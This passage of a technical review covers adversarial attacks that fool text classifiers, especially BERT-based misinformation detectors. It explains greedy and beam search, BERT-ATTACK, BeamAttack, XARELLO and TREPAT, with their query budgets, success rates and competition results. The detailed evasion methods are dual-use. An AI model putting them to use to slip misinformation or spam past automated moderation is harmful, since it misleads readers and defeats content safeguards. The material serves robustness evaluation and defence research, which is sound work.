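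- A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a hidden state. Here the state must be a single number, the weights on the previous state and on the output must be positive, and the activation function must be non-decreasing and concave, so that it flattens as its input grows.

Real classifiers rarely meet these conditions. The usual activation functions (ReLU, sigmoid and tanh) are not concave everywhere, and the recurrent network that Lei and colleagues attacked had 512 hidden units instead of one.

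The conditions for the convolutional network also seem too weak to support the result. Suppose a two-word window has a response of 0, another window has a response of 1, and each of two edits would raise the first window's response by 1. Either edit alone leaves the strongest response at 1, but both together raise it to 2. The second edit therefore helps more than the first, although the example meets every stated condition.

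Softmax can also turn diminishing returns into growing ones. If the wrong class starts 3 points behind in raw score and each edit closes the gap by 1 point, its probability rises from 4.7% to 11.9%, 26.9% and 50%. With two classes, this does not change which edit greedy search prefers, but the 63% guarantee then applies to the raw score, not the probability. The theory helps explain why greedy search often does well, but it doesn't guarantee this for the classifiers people actually use.

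### How interacting edits defeat greedy search

Greedy search can fail badly when two edits work only in combination. This might happen if a sentence contains two loaded words and either one is enough to keep the classifier confident. The following numbers are invented to show the effect:

| Edits applied | Probability of the original class |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| A | 0.80 |
| B | 0.88 |
| C | 0.87 |
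| A + B | 0.75 |
| A + C | 0.76 |
| B + C | 0.40 |

Suppose the attacker may apply two edits. Greedy search tries each of the three alone and keeps A, which lowers the probability most. It then tries A + B and A + C and chooses A + B, but the attack fails because the probability is still 0.75. It never tries B + C, the only pair that brings the probability below 0.5. Its total gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.50, or 30%, while submodularity would guarantee at least 75% for two edits. The function is not submodular here, because C lowers the probability by 0.03 on its own and by 0.48 after B.

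Beam search keeps the k best variants at each step and extends all of them. With a beam of two, it keeps A and C after the first step. Extending C gives B + C at 0.40, and the attack succeeds. This takes six queries, compared with five for greedy search, not counting the query for the original text.

A wider beam finds such a pair only if at least one of the two edits does well enough alone to stay in the beam. If the list contained two more edits that each gave 0.85, a beam of two would keep A and one of those, and would miss B + C as well.

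### Paraphrasing sentences before words

Lei and colleagues' own attack combines sentence and word replacements. A paraphrasing model writes up to 15 alternatives for each sentence, and a similarity measure based on word vectors filters out those that differ too much in meaning. Greedy search then substitutes the paraphrase that most raises the probability of the wrong class, and repeats this until that probability reaches 0.7 or the attack reaches its limit on changed sentences. If the probability is still below 0.7, the attack then replaces individual words.

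When replacing words, the attack uses the classifier's gradient, which measures how strongly the output would change if each word's vector changed slightly. It tries combinations of replacements for the five words with the largest gradients, so it can find some pairs that ordinary greedy search would miss. However, computing gradients requires access to the classifier's internals, not just its scores.

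The table gives the accuracy of two networks before and after the attack. The LSTM is a common type of recurrent network. The joint attack could change up to 20% of the words, and up to 20% of the sentences (60% in emails). For comparison, Lei and colleagues also ran an earlier greedy attack with the same word lists. It could change up to half the words but no whole sentences.

| Texts | Network | Before | Joint attack | Greedy word attack |
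|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake and real news | Convolutional | 93.1% | 35.4% | 70.5% |
| Fake and real news | LSTM | 93.3% | 16.5% | 22.8% |
| Spam and ordinary emails | Convolutional | 99.1% | 48.6% | 63.5% |
| Spam and ordinary emails | LSTM | 99.7% | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| Yelp reviews | Convolutional | 93.6% | 23.1% | 41.2% |
| Yelp reviews | LSTM | 96.4% | 30.0% | 29.2% |

The joint attack was more effective in five of the six cases, even though it could change fewer words. Sentence paraphrases helped most when the attack could change few words. On Yelp reviews, an attack that changed 10% of the words succeeded about 5% of the time, but almost 60% of the time if it could first paraphrase up to 60% of the sentences. In a long, affectionate review of a dog groomer, replacing only the sentence "The pricing is also cheaper than some of the big name conglomerates out there" with "The price is cheaper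 than some of the big names below" changed the LSTM's prediction from 100% positive to 100% negative.

In a separate test with word changes only, searching over combinations of five words also beat greedy search, which changes one word at a time. The combination search succeeded on 45.4% of news articles, compared with 28.4% for greedy search, and on 55.9% of Yelp reviews, compared with 45.0%. It took roughly a quarter of the time. Interactions between words may explain part of the difference, but the convolutional network in this test used dropout while classifying, which makes its output slightly random. Lei and colleagues suggest that this noise could hide the effect of changing a single word, which would put greedy search at a disadvantage even if words did not interact.

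Five people also labelled a mixture of original and altered texts, and Lei and colleagues report that they did about equally well on both. For news, this is weak evidence that the changes preserved meaning, because the majority vote was right on only 50% of the altered articles, no better than guessing between fake and real.

### BERT-ATTACK

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, introduced a greedy attack that needs only the victim's scores. It became a standard point of comparison, and works as follows:

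1. The attack masks each word in turn and submits the result. The drop in the score of the correct class is the word's importance. The attack ranks the words and keeps a fixed percentage from the top of the list.
2. A separate copy of BERT reads the text once and proposes the K most probable words for each position. The text stays unmasked, because in "I like the cat" a masked final word could just as well be "dog". The attack removes stop words (very common words such as "the") and, in sentiment tasks, antonyms.
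3. Starting with the most important word, the attack submits each candidate. If one changes the decision, the attack ends. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

The third step requires less computation than full greedy search, which tries every remaining position again after each edit. However, it ranks the words using the original text, so the ranking cannot reflect how the first edits change the importance of the other words.

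Li and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers and compared the results with TextFooler:

| Texts (average length) | Accuracy before → after | Words changed | Queries per text | TextFooler's queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news (885 words) | 97.8% → 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 | 4,403 |
| Yelp reviews (157 words) | 95.6% → 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 | 743 |
| IMDB film reviews (215 words) | 90.9% → 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 1,134 |
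| News topics (43 words) | 94.2% → 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 | 357 |

Changing about ten words was enough to fool the classifier on an average fake-news article. But ranking the words takes one query per word, so the attack used more than half of its 1,558 queries to choose which words to change.

### BeamAttack

*BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) keeps this general plan but replaces the greedy step with a beam of ten and widens the candidate lists. For each word, the attack takes 50 candidates from BERT and 50 from a space of word vectors, then discards those with a different part of speech or too low a sentence similarity. It works through the words in order of importance and tries every candidate in every variant in the beam. It then selects the ten best from the new variants and the previous ten, so a variant can stay in the beam without any change to the current word. If several variants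 change the classifier's decision in the same round, the attack returns the one closest in meaning to the original.

On short film reviews, BeamAttack fooled a BERT classifier in 97.9% of cases and changed 9.7% of the words. BERT-ATTACK fooled it in 88.4% of cases and changed 15.3% of the words. One review praised a play for creating "an enormous feeling of empathy for its characters". BeamAttack changed only "empathy" to "pity", while TextFooler replaced three words, including "characters", which became "specs".

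The improvement took about three times as many queries, 650 per review compared with 208 for BERT-ATTACK. Another attack, which used particle swarm optimisation (a more exhaustive search that evolves many variants at once), took 5,125 queries and succeeded less often, at 92.5%. These attacks also use different word lists, so the differences between them are not due to the beam alone. Zhu and colleagues varied only the beam size, and success on film reviews rose as the beam widened from one, which is the same as greedy search. They reported a gain over greedy search of at most 7%.

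*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) extended the method and tested it with BODEGA. This version takes all its candidates from RoBERTa and adds the options of skipping or deleting each word. Skipping avoids changes that do not help, and deletion can work where no replacement does, though it may leave a broken sentence. The search stops after finding a set number of successful variants, usually ten, and returns the one that BLEURT rates closest to the original.

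The attack's overall success rate in the paper's analysis is 97.16%, or 6,503 successes, although the abstract claims over 99%. The rate was 99% or more in nine of the fifteen combinations of task and classifier, but on rumour threads it was only 80% against BERT and 87% against an adversarially trained RoBERTa.

The cost depends mostly on the beam size k and on the number b of replacements tried per word, because each round can submit up to k × b variants. For propaganda sentences and the hardened RoBERTa, Fazla and colleagues chose k = 60 and b = 80, which allows 4,800 queries per round. They also tested smaller and larger beams on 30 of these sentences, with b equal to k:

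| Beam size | Queries per sentence | Success rate | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 531 | 93% | 0.44 |
| 20 | 1,334 | 100% | 0.47 |
| 60 | 7,152 | 100% | 0.53 |
| 100 | 16,500 | 100% | 0.55 |

A beam width of 20 was enough to change every decision. Widening it to 100 took twelve times as many queries and only made the rewritten texts look closer to the originals. In the full test, rumour threads needed the most queries, an average of 15,458 against the hardened RoBERTa. At 100 queries a day, attacking one thread would take about five months.

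Fazla and colleagues also tried using LIME to find better targets. LIME explains a prediction by submitting many altered copies of the text and fitting a simple model to the results. In one comparison on fact-checking texts, it raised the BODEGA score from 0.78 to 0.80 but increased the number of queries from 733 to 5,520. On rumour threads, it lowered the success rate from 90% to 70%.

### The InCrediblAE competition

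The extended BeamAttack began as an entry in InCrediblAE, the 2024 competition built on BODEGA. Six teams attacked three classifiers in each of five domains: the four BODEGA tasks and a new one on tweets about COVID-19. The classifiers were a BiLSTM (a small network that reads a text in both directions), BERT, and a RoBERTa model that the organisers kept secret until a week before the deadline. The organisers had hardened the RoBERTa model by generating adversarial examples with BERT-ATTACK and adding the successful ones to its training data.

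The organisers ranked the teams by BODEGA score, averaged over all fifteen combinations. For the human check, they took 100 successful examples from each team, all from the combination of fact checking and the hardened RoBERTa. One participant and one organiser judged each of the 600 pairs, and another organiser settled disagreements. The last two columns below cover only that combination.

| Entry | Main method | Average BODEGA score | Queries per text, lowest to highest average | Success rate | Meaning kept |
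|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Several word-replacement attacks in sequence | 0.746 | Not reported | 100% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Extended BeamAttack | 0.707 | 499–15,458 | 100% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | Lookalike letters and split words, chosen by a genetic algorithm | 0.486 | 39–471 | 100% | 62% |
| Palöri | Greedy word replacement | 0.478 | 52–1,513 | 100% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Lookalike letters or word replacement | 0.385 | 142–2,894 | 68% | 96% |
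| SINAI | Lookalike letters | 0.351 | 32–507 | 50% | 99% |

BERT-ATTACK would have scored 0.426 and placed fifth. The human ranking almost reverses the automatic one. OpenFact's changes often altered a date or place. TextTrojaners chose words that fitted the context without comparing them with the words they replaced, and in one example it turned "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" into "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". The annotators judged 30% of its examples to be nonsense and another 63% to have a different meaning.

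BLEURT, the model that supplies the semantic part of the score, did not detect these changes in meaning. On the fact-checking texts, it gave TextTrojaners an average of 0.84 and MMU_NLP 0.78, although people judged that only 7% of TextTrojaners' examples had kept their meaning, compared with 96% of MMU_NLP's. A beam search that selects the variant with the best BLEURT score can therefore still select a false or absurd claim.

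The human ranking is also incomplete because it covers only successful examples. SINAI kept the meaning almost every time but fooled the classifier on only half the texts. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of the share of texts on which each entry fooled the classifier and kept the meaning: 65% for MMU_NLP, 62% for TurQUaz and 49% for SINAI, compared with 14% for Palöri, 11% for OpenFact and 7% for TextTrojaners. The top three all relied on altered characters rather than paraphrase. Fact checking leaves little room for rewording, so the order might well be different for propaganda or partisan news. Przybyła and colleagues point out that readers might also distrust a post with oddly shaped letters.

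TurQUaz also asked two language models, Llama 3 and Mistral, to paraphrase the texts or to pick out words to change. Neither approach did as well as the genetic algorithm, though the BODEGA score favours small edits.

On propaganda, the hardened RoBERTa resisted BERT-ATTACK, the attack used to train it, better than it resisted the competition entries. BERT-ATTACK's success rate was 70% against BERT and 32% against the hardened model. OpenFact's success rate fell only from 97% to 93%. TextTrojaners' fell from 99% to 97%, but its queries rose from 4,097 to 10,287 per sentence and its semantic similarity fell from 0.71 to 0.55. In fact checking, BERT-ATTACK succeeded slightly more often against the hardened model (79%) than against BERT (77%). Because BERT and RoBERTa are different models, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the extra training.

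### Learning from earlier attempts

All of these searches start afresh with each text. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Know Thine Enemy*, built an attack called XARELLO that learns from its earlier attempts, as an experienced spreader of misinformation would. It uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network learns to predict the total reward that an action will eventually bring. Each action replaces one token (a word or part of a word) with one of 20 candidates that BERT proposes for that position. An action that changes the victim's decision receives a reward of 1. For any other action, the reward is the change in the victim's probability for the other class, which is negative if that probability falls.

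In the adaptation phase, XARELLO trains on a separate set of texts. It makes five attempts at each text, with up to five replacements per attempt, and goes through the set 20 times. The network is then frozen. In the attack phase, XARELLO always makes the replacement with the highest predicted reward. It starts with attempts of up to five replacements and allows longer attempts if those fail.

The table shows success rates against BERT, with the average number of queries in brackets. Comparing XARELLO with its unadapted version shows how much of the result is due to learning.

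| Task | BERT-ATTACK | XARELLO without adaptation | XARELLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 69.7% (80) | 76.9% (90) | 96.2% (30) |
| Fact checking | 77.0% (147) | 86.2% (74) | 99.5% (7) |
| Rumours | 43.9% (774) | 33.3% (764) | 43.6% (632) |
| Partisan news | 96.5% (648) | 56.0% (600) | 58.3% (564) |

XARELLO made large gains on short texts, and on fact checking it needed only about seven queries. It learned much less on long texts. A news article often fills the window of 512 tokens, which gives 512 × 20 = 10,240 possible actions. Five replacements are rarely enough to change the decision on such a text, so the network seldom receives the full reward during training. Przybyła and colleagues had also fine-tuned Gemma, a language model with two billion parameters, for the same tasks. Gemma was larger and more accurate than BERT, but the attack did better against it, with an average BODEGA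 score of 0.58 compared with 0.46 against BERT.

An ordinary user could realistically make seven queries, but, as with the trained paraphrasers, that number excludes the queries made during practice. For fact checking, XARELLO used 3,200 texts for practice and 400 more to monitor progress. If each replacement takes one query, 20 passes over these texts with 5 to 25 replacements per text would take 360,000 to 1.8 million queries. XARELLO then uses about 139 fewer queries per text than BERT-ATTACK, so it would need to attack between 2,600 and 13,000 texts before its total fell below BERT-ATTACK's.

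Many of the learned replacements are also not paraphrases. Przybyła and colleagues examined 67 successful attacks on propaganda sentences and found that XARELLO relied heavily on swapping parts of words, which produced non-words such as "hypoclipically" for "hypocritically". Other edits replaced an emotive word with a bland one, for example "injustice" with "work". If the emotive word made the sentence propaganda, the classifier's new label may have been correct.

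### Attacks that change a single word

Search over combinations matters only when no single edit is enough. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) examined how often existing attacks had changed just one word. Against a BERT classifier of film reviews, 49% of TextFooler's successful examples had a single changed word, as did 66% of those from CLARE, which can also insert and merge words. On news topics, the shares were 17% and 39%. Fazla and colleagues' counts imply a share of about 36% for their version of BeamAttack across all tasks and victim classifiers.

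Xu and colleagues then measured how often each word in the classifier's vocabulary could cause an error. They define κ(w) as the share of correctly classified texts that the classifier can be made to misclassify by replacing a single word with w. The classifier's robustness, ρ, is 1 minus the average of κ over the vocabulary. Computing ρ exactly required trying about 30,000 words in every position of every text, which took 197 hours on a graphics processor for the news topics and 115 hours for the film reviews.

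Ninety-five percent of the words in the vocabulary could each change the classifier's decision on at least 6.5% of news texts and 12.4% of film reviews. The most powerful 0.1%, about 30 words, could do so on as many as 38.7% and 49.4%, respectively. These figures include replacements that change the meaning or break the grammar, so they measure how unstable the classifier is rather than how many valid adversarial examples exist.

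To produce usable examples, Xu and colleagues built SP-Attack, which takes the 50 words with the highest κ and tries them in different positions in a new text. It chooses among the variants that fool the classifier based on their fluency and similarity to the original, and an attack counts as a success only if the sentence similarity is above 0.8. SP-Attack fooled BERT on 82.7% of news texts and 93.5% of film reviews, compared with 84.4% and 90.0% for CLARE, which can change any number of words. Finding the 50 words quickly requires the classifier's gradients, so Xu and colleagues suggest that the realistic threat is an insider who leaks the list.

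Human judges said 87% of the altered news texts and 93% of the altered reviews still fit their original label, higher shares than for TextFooler or CLARE. But they rated similarity to the original at 3.47 out of 5 for news and 4.02 for reviews. The news examples would be below the threshold of 4 that Morris and colleagues set for preserved meaning, even though each differs from its original by one word.

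Xu and colleagues also retrained the classifiers on texts with one word replaced, often chosen by gradient to do the most harm. This lowered SP-Attack's success rate against BERT from 82.7% to 33.7% on news and from 93.5% to 61.8% on film reviews, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Retraining usually made attacks that change several words less successful too, but for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the success rate on film reviews rose slightly, from 73.2% to 73.4%.

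## How a rewrite is split into small edits and recombined

Most of the search attacks in the previous section choose replacements one word at a time. TREPAT, the attack that produced the example about food prices, takes its replacements from a language model's rewrites of the text. In early trials, Przybyła and colleagues found that whole rewrites were seldom useful as adversarial examples because they changed too many things at once. TREPAT therefore splits each rewrite into atomic edits and searches for a combination that changes the classifier's decision.

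### The steps of the algorithm

1. TREPAT cuts the text into fragments. It separates a claim from its evidence, splits at line breaks, and then splits into sentences. It also splits sentences at dashes, quotation marks, commas and colons, provided the resulting pieces have at least 60 characters.
2. A language model writes five rewrites of each fragment.
3. TREPAT compares each rewrite with its fragment and records the differences as edits.
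4. It discards unsuitable edits and stores the rest in one collection for the whole text, along with their positions.
5. It applies the edits by beam search, keeping the five variants that most reduce the probability of the original class.
6. If no applicable edits remain, the language model rewrites the best variant so far, and the process continues with the new edits.

The attack ends when a variant changes the decision or the query budget runs out.

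The fragment sizes are a compromise between two problems: small language models tended to leave out parts of long sentences, but fragments shorter than 60 characters gave them too little context to preserve the meaning. The sentence about food prices has no internal punctuation, so it stays whole.

Przybyła and colleagues tried six kinds of instruction, including requests for a simpler, more formal or less formal version, and all six told the language model to preserve the meaning. The models were openly available and had between one and nine billion parameters, so an attacker can run them privately. Rewriting uses computing time but requires no queries to the victim classifier.

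TREPAT applies an edit only in the place it came from. Replacing "discontent" with "unease" works in the sentence about food prices, but would spoil the phrase "the winter of our discontent".

### Finding the differences

TREPAT compares a rewrite with the original using an algorithm from *The String-to-String Correction Problem* (Wagner and Fischer, 1974), which was proposed for uses such as spelling correction. The algorithm computes the edit distance between two texts and the operations that produce it. TREPAT counts operations on tokens, while Wagner and Fischer counted them on characters, as the BODEGA score does. In the examples below, each word or punctuation mark is one token, and each replacement, deletion or insertion adds 1 to the distance.

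Let D(i, j) be the smallest number of operations that turns the first i tokens of the original into the first j tokens of the rewrite. If one side is empty, the only option is to delete or insert everything, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Every other value is the smallest of three:

- D(i − 1, j − 1) + c, where c is 0 if token i of the original equals token j of the rewrite, and 1 if the algorithm has to replace it
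- D(i − 1, j) + 1, which deletes token i of the original
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, which inserts token j of the rewrite

These three options are enough because the algorithm never changes the order of tokens. Lines drawn from original tokens to the tokens that take their place in the rewrite therefore never cross. Either a line joins the last tokens of the two sequences, or at least one of those tokens has no line and was deleted or inserted. Each option leaves a shorter pair of sequences whose distance the algorithm has already computed.

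The original sentence, "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent.", has 12 tokens. The rewrite, "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease.", has 11. The opening "The recent" matches, so D(2, 2) = 0. Replacing "rise" with "surge" and "of" with "in" raises the distance to 2, and "food prices" matches again, so D(6, 6) = 2. The next part of the calculation looks like this, with the original down the side and the rewrite along the top:

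| | … prices | has | caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **… prices** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **is** | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **resulting** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **in** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The bottom-right value is the smallest of 4 + 1 (replace "in" with "caused"), 4 + 1 (delete "in") and 5 + 1 (insert "caused"), which is 5. The word "widespread" matches, so the distance stays at 5. Replacing "discontent" with "unease" raises it to 6, and the full stop matches, so the token distance between the two sentences is 6.

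To recover the operations themselves, the algorithm works backwards from the last value and follows the choices that produced each minimum. Here it finds a tie, because deleting any one of "is", "resulting" and "in" and replacing the other two costs the same. Wagner and Fischer's procedure checks for deletions first, so it deletes "in". The six operations are then:

- replace "rise" with "surge"
- replace "of" with "in"
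- replace "is" with "has"
- replace "resulting" with "caused"
- delete "in"
- replace "discontent" with "unease"

TREPAT merges neighbouring operations into one edit. The unchanged words "food prices" and "widespread" separate the six operations into three groups, which become the three atomic edits from the first section. The tie doesn't matter here because all three ways of aligning the middle group merge into the same edit, "is resulting in" → "has caused".

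Without merging, the six operations would give 2⁶ − 1 = 63 variants, including nonsense such as "food prices has resulting in widespread discontent". The three merged edits give only seven, all acceptable English.

Grammar correction researchers had already faced this problem, because they need to split a teacher's corrected sentence into separate corrections. Felice, Bryant and Briscoe report in *Automatic Extraction of Learner Errors in ESL Sentences Using Linguistically Enhanced Alignments* that Swanson and Yamangil merged all adjacent differences in 2012, which is also TREPAT's rule. Felice and colleagues added linguistic information to the comparison and got results closer to those of human annotators. ERRANT, a tool that uses this approach, is more likely to pair related words such as "meet" and "meeting", and merges neighbouring changes only where certain rules apply, according to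 *Multilingual Grammatical Error Annotation* (2025). It can also detect words that have been reordered over a short distance, but when a word moves further, it treats the move as one deletion and one insertion, as *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models* (2023) points out.

### Which edits TREPAT keeps

TREPAT discards any edit that consists only of insertions or only of deletions. Przybyła and colleagues explain that these edits often come from rewrites that move content within a fragment. For example, a model might turn "Yesterday the council approved the plan" into "The council approved the plan yesterday". Matched tokens must stay in the same order, so the comparison produces one edit that deletes "yesterday" from the start and another that inserts it at the end. Applying both preserves the meaning, but applying only the deletion loses the date, and applying only the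 insertion repeats it.

A more general reason to distrust such edits is that deleting or inserting a phrase, by default, changes what a sentence implies. According to MacCartney and Manning's *An extended model of natural logic*, a deletion normally makes an expression more general ("red car" becomes "car") and an insertion makes it more specific ("sing" becomes "sing off-key"). A replacement can leave the meaning unchanged, as when "couch" becomes "sofa". Some deletions are harmless, such as removing an unnecessary "very", and TREPAT loses those as well.

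The size limits exclude any edit that changes more than two thirds of its fragment or more than one third of the whole text. The whole-text limit is stricter when the fragment is longer than half the text, so an edit to a one-sentence text can change at most a third of the sentence. In a 700-word article, one third of the text is more than 230 words, so only the fragment limit has any effect.

Przybyła and colleagues found that these filters removed most rewrites that replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms. Language models often make such replacements, which stray too far from the original to be useful. This is a particular problem for misinformation, where crude or sensitive topics are common.

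The size limits apply to each edit separately, not to the total change. The three edits to the sentence about food prices affect 6 of its 12 tokens in total, which would exceed the limit of one third if they were a single edit. TREPAT can still apply all three and recreate the whole rewrite.

Finally, TREPAT never combines edits that overlap. For example, if "has caused" has already replaced "is resulting in", an edit from another rewrite that changes "resulting in" to "causing" can no longer be applied, because "resulting in" is gone. TREPAT can combine edits that do not overlap even if they come from different rewrites, so a variant can mix wordings that the language model never wrote together.

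The rule against overlaps greatly reduces the number of combinations. If five rewrites each offer a different replacement for the same three parts of a sentence, there are 15 edits. Each part can stay as it is or take one of its five replacements, which gives 6³ − 1 = 215 variants, compared with 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 if all the edits were compatible.

### An earlier meaning of "atomic edit"

In *WikiAtomicEdits*, Faruqui, Pavlick and colleagues (2018) used the term "atomic edit" differently, to mean inserting or deleting a single contiguous phrase in a sentence. They collected 43 million of these edits in eight languages from Wikipedia's revision history. TREPAT discards such edits and keeps replacements, so the two sets do not overlap.

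Both uses of the term resemble MacCartney's older definition from research on logic and language, which Faruqui and colleagues cite. That definition covers insertions, deletions and substitutions, but requires the expression to be well formed before and after the edit. The Wikipedia collection roughly meets this requirement because a person wrote both versions of each sentence. For 78% of the 5,000 English edits checked, all five annotators agreed that inserting the phrase gave a well-formed sentence.

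TREPAT's edits are the stretches of text that differ between the original sentence and the language model's rewrite, and they need not be grammatical units. The model wrote only the version that contains all of these edits, so if TREPAT applies only some of them, it produces a sentence that neither the original writer nor the model wrote.

The Wikipedia edits also support TREPAT's decision to discard pure insertions. Faruqui and colleagues classified 100 insertions by hand and found that 43 added information that the original author had not meant to convey, while only 9 improved fluency or flow. The proportions would probably differ in rewrites because Wikipedia editors, unlike paraphrasers, want to add information, but insertions can clearly change a text's meaning in many ways.

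### What 50 queries can cover

Suppose TREPAT has collected 20 edits that are all compatible with each other. They can be combined into 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 variants, far more than anyone could submit. The following table shows how many of them a beam search of width five would test. These figures are calculated from the rules above, not measured.

| Edits in the variant | Possible variants | Variants the search would test | Total queries so far |
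|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 190 | up to 85 | up to 105 |
| 3 | 1,140 | up to 90 | up to 195 |

After testing the 20 single edits, the search keeps the best five and combines each with the 19 others. This gives 5 × 19 = 95 pairs, or 85 after removing the 10 duplicates that combine two of the best five. With a budget of 50 queries, 30 remain after the single edits, enough to test about a third of the 85 pairs, or 16% of all 190 possible pairs. The search therefore never reaches combinations of three edits.

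Five compatible edits can be combined into 31 variants, so 50 queries would be enough to test every one. Six edits give 63 variants, too many for 50 queries. Przybyła and colleagues chose a beam width of five because a single rewrite typically produced about five edits in their early trials. With that width, the search can keep all of a rewrite's edits after the first step if only that rewrite is useful.

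Long texts produce many more edits. An average news article in BODEGA would have roughly 29 sentences if its sentences were as long as those in the propaganda task. Five rewrites per sentence with five edits each would give over 700 edits. Filtering and repeated suggestions would reduce that number, but 50 queries would probably still not be enough to try each edit once. If the search tests each edit on its own before testing any pair, it will rarely combine edits in an article, so the attack depends on finding one edit that fools the classifier by itself.

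Short texts are more likely to reach the restart. If all seven variants of the sentence about food prices failed, 43 queries would remain for new rewrites of the best variant. TREPAT could then change words it had already changed.

However, each restart also makes it easier for the meaning to drift. The language model is meant to preserve the meaning of the latest variant, which may already differ from the original, and TREPAT does not check the model's output against the original text. Since the search uses only the classifier's probability, a garbled sentence becomes the new starting point if it lowers that probability more than a good paraphrase does.

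### When edits depend on each other

Splitting works well for the sentence about food prices because each edit makes sense without the others, but some edits depend on each other. For example, a model might rewrite "The report on food prices is alarming" as "The figures on food prices are alarming". The unchanged words "on food prices" separate the edits "report" → "figures" and "is" → "are", and applying only one breaks subject-verb agreement. Przybyła and colleagues report that TREPAT seems to make fewer such errors than the attacks they compared it with, so the problem may be uncommon in practice.

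An edit's effect on meaning can also depend on other edits. MacCartney and Manning point out that "some parrots talk" implies "some birds talk", whereas "no fish talk" implies "no carp talk". Replacing a noun with a more general one therefore weakens a sentence with "some" but strengthens one with "no". If another edit changes "some" to "no" or "few", a replacement that was harmless may no longer be.

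Some of TREPAT's published examples repeat words or whole phrases. Przybyła and colleagues attribute the repetition to the language model's tendency to hallucinate. But recombining the edits could cause the same repetition even if the model's rewrites were accurate.

The clearest example is a fact-checking text about the American football player Colin Kaepernick. According to its evidence, the San Francisco 49ers selected him in the second round of the 2011 NFL draft, the league's annual selection of new players. In TREPAT's version, he was "selected by the 2011 nfl draft, kaepernick was selected by the 2011 nfl draft".

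Przybyła and colleagues do not give the rewrite behind this example, but a perfectly accurate one could have produced it. Suppose the model had only reversed the two halves of the sentence: "In the second round of the 2011 NFL draft, Kaepernick was selected by the San Francisco 49ers." The cheapest alignment is then:

| Part of the sentence | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Opening edit | Kaepernick was selected by | In the second round of |
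| Unchanged | the | the |
| Middle edit | San Francisco 49ers in the second round of | 2011 NFL draft, Kaepernick was selected by |
| Unchanged | the | the |
| Closing edit | 2011 NFL draft | San Francisco 49ers |

Applying only the middle edit produces TREPAT's sentence word for word. A language model would have had little apparent reason to write that sentence itself, so recombination seems the more likely cause, though this is an inference made without the actual rewrite.

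The filter against pure insertions and deletions is meant to catch moved content, but it would not have caught this edit. Treating the change as a move would mean deleting eight words at the beginning and reinserting them at the end with a comma, which takes 17 operations. Matching the two occurrences of "the" and replacing almost everything else takes only 16, so the algorithm uses replacements and the moved phrase looks like three ordinary edits. The middle edit is also within both size limits, since it covers 8 of the 18 tokens in the sentence and 8 of about 30 in the whole text.

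The claim to be checked in this example is that Kaepernick starts for the San Francisco 49ers, and the altered evidence no longer mentions the team. This loss matters more than the repeated information that Przybyła and colleagues use the example to illustrate, because a classifier that changes its verdict after the edit may be responding correctly to weaker evidence.

A smaller repetition appears in the claim about *Hannah and Her Sisters*, where TREPAT changed "an american 1986 film" to "an american 1986 american movie". If the model had written "a 1986 American movie", one of the alignments with the fewest word changes would keep "1986" and produce two edits, "an american" → "a" and "film" → "american movie". Applying only the second edit gives the published text.

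This reconstruction is less certain because other alignments also take four operations. One replaces all four words, and these replacements merge into a single edit, so no repetition is possible. If capitalization is ignored, another keeps "american" and includes the edit "1986 film" → "movie", which would delete the year if applied alone. Przybyła and colleagues do not specify how TREPAT chooses between alignments with the same number of operations. The choice made no difference to the sentence about food prices, but here it determines whether an edit can damage the claim.

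Cutting the text into fragments can cause a similar problem. In a sentence about the *Guardian* newspaper, TREPAT replaced "rowed back" with "it revised", leaving a surplus "it" after the subject. Przybyła and colleagues count this among the successful changes. The replaced words come directly after a dash, and the pieces on either side are long enough for TREPAT to split the text there. If it did, the model received a fragment with no subject and may have added "it" to make a complete sentence.

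Some odd phrases have a less clear origin. One news article ended up with "their sincerely-held belief beliefs". Either explanation is possible, because Przybyła and colleagues do not quote the original phrase.

A more reliable language model should hallucinate less, but it would not prevent errors from recombination, and a model that reorders sentences more freely might cause more of them. The method could detect moved phrases and apply the related edits together. It could also have a language model check each variant for fluency and meaning before submitting it, which would take computing time but no queries to the victim classifier.

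## Small edits against whole rewrites under a limit of 50 queries

Splitting a rewrite into atomic edits takes extra queries, because the attacker has to test the pieces separately. Przybyła and colleagues tested whether this is worthwhile by running two versions of TREPAT. TREPAT-full splits the rewrites and searches over the edits, as described in the previous section. TREPAT-simple submits the language model's rewrites as they are. Both versions attacked the same classifiers with the same texts, received the classifier's probabilities and were limited to 50 queries per text.

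The tests covered the four BODEGA tasks, each with four victim classifiers, for a total of 16 combinations. The victims were a BiLSTM, BERT, and the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma.

### Choosing a language model and an instruction

Before the main test, Przybyła and colleagues compared six language models on 400 separate development texts per task, giving each model the same plain request to rephrase. The table gives their BODEGA scores, averaged over the four victim classifiers. The last column is the mean of the other four.

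| Language model | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours | Partisan news | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.230 | 0.301 | 0.138 | 0.169 | 0.209 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.212 | 0.232 | 0.096 | 0.151 | 0.173 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.223 | 0.306 | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.201 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 0.242 | 0.304 | 0.131 | 0.141 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.237 | 0.304 | 0.101 | 0.158 | 0.200 |
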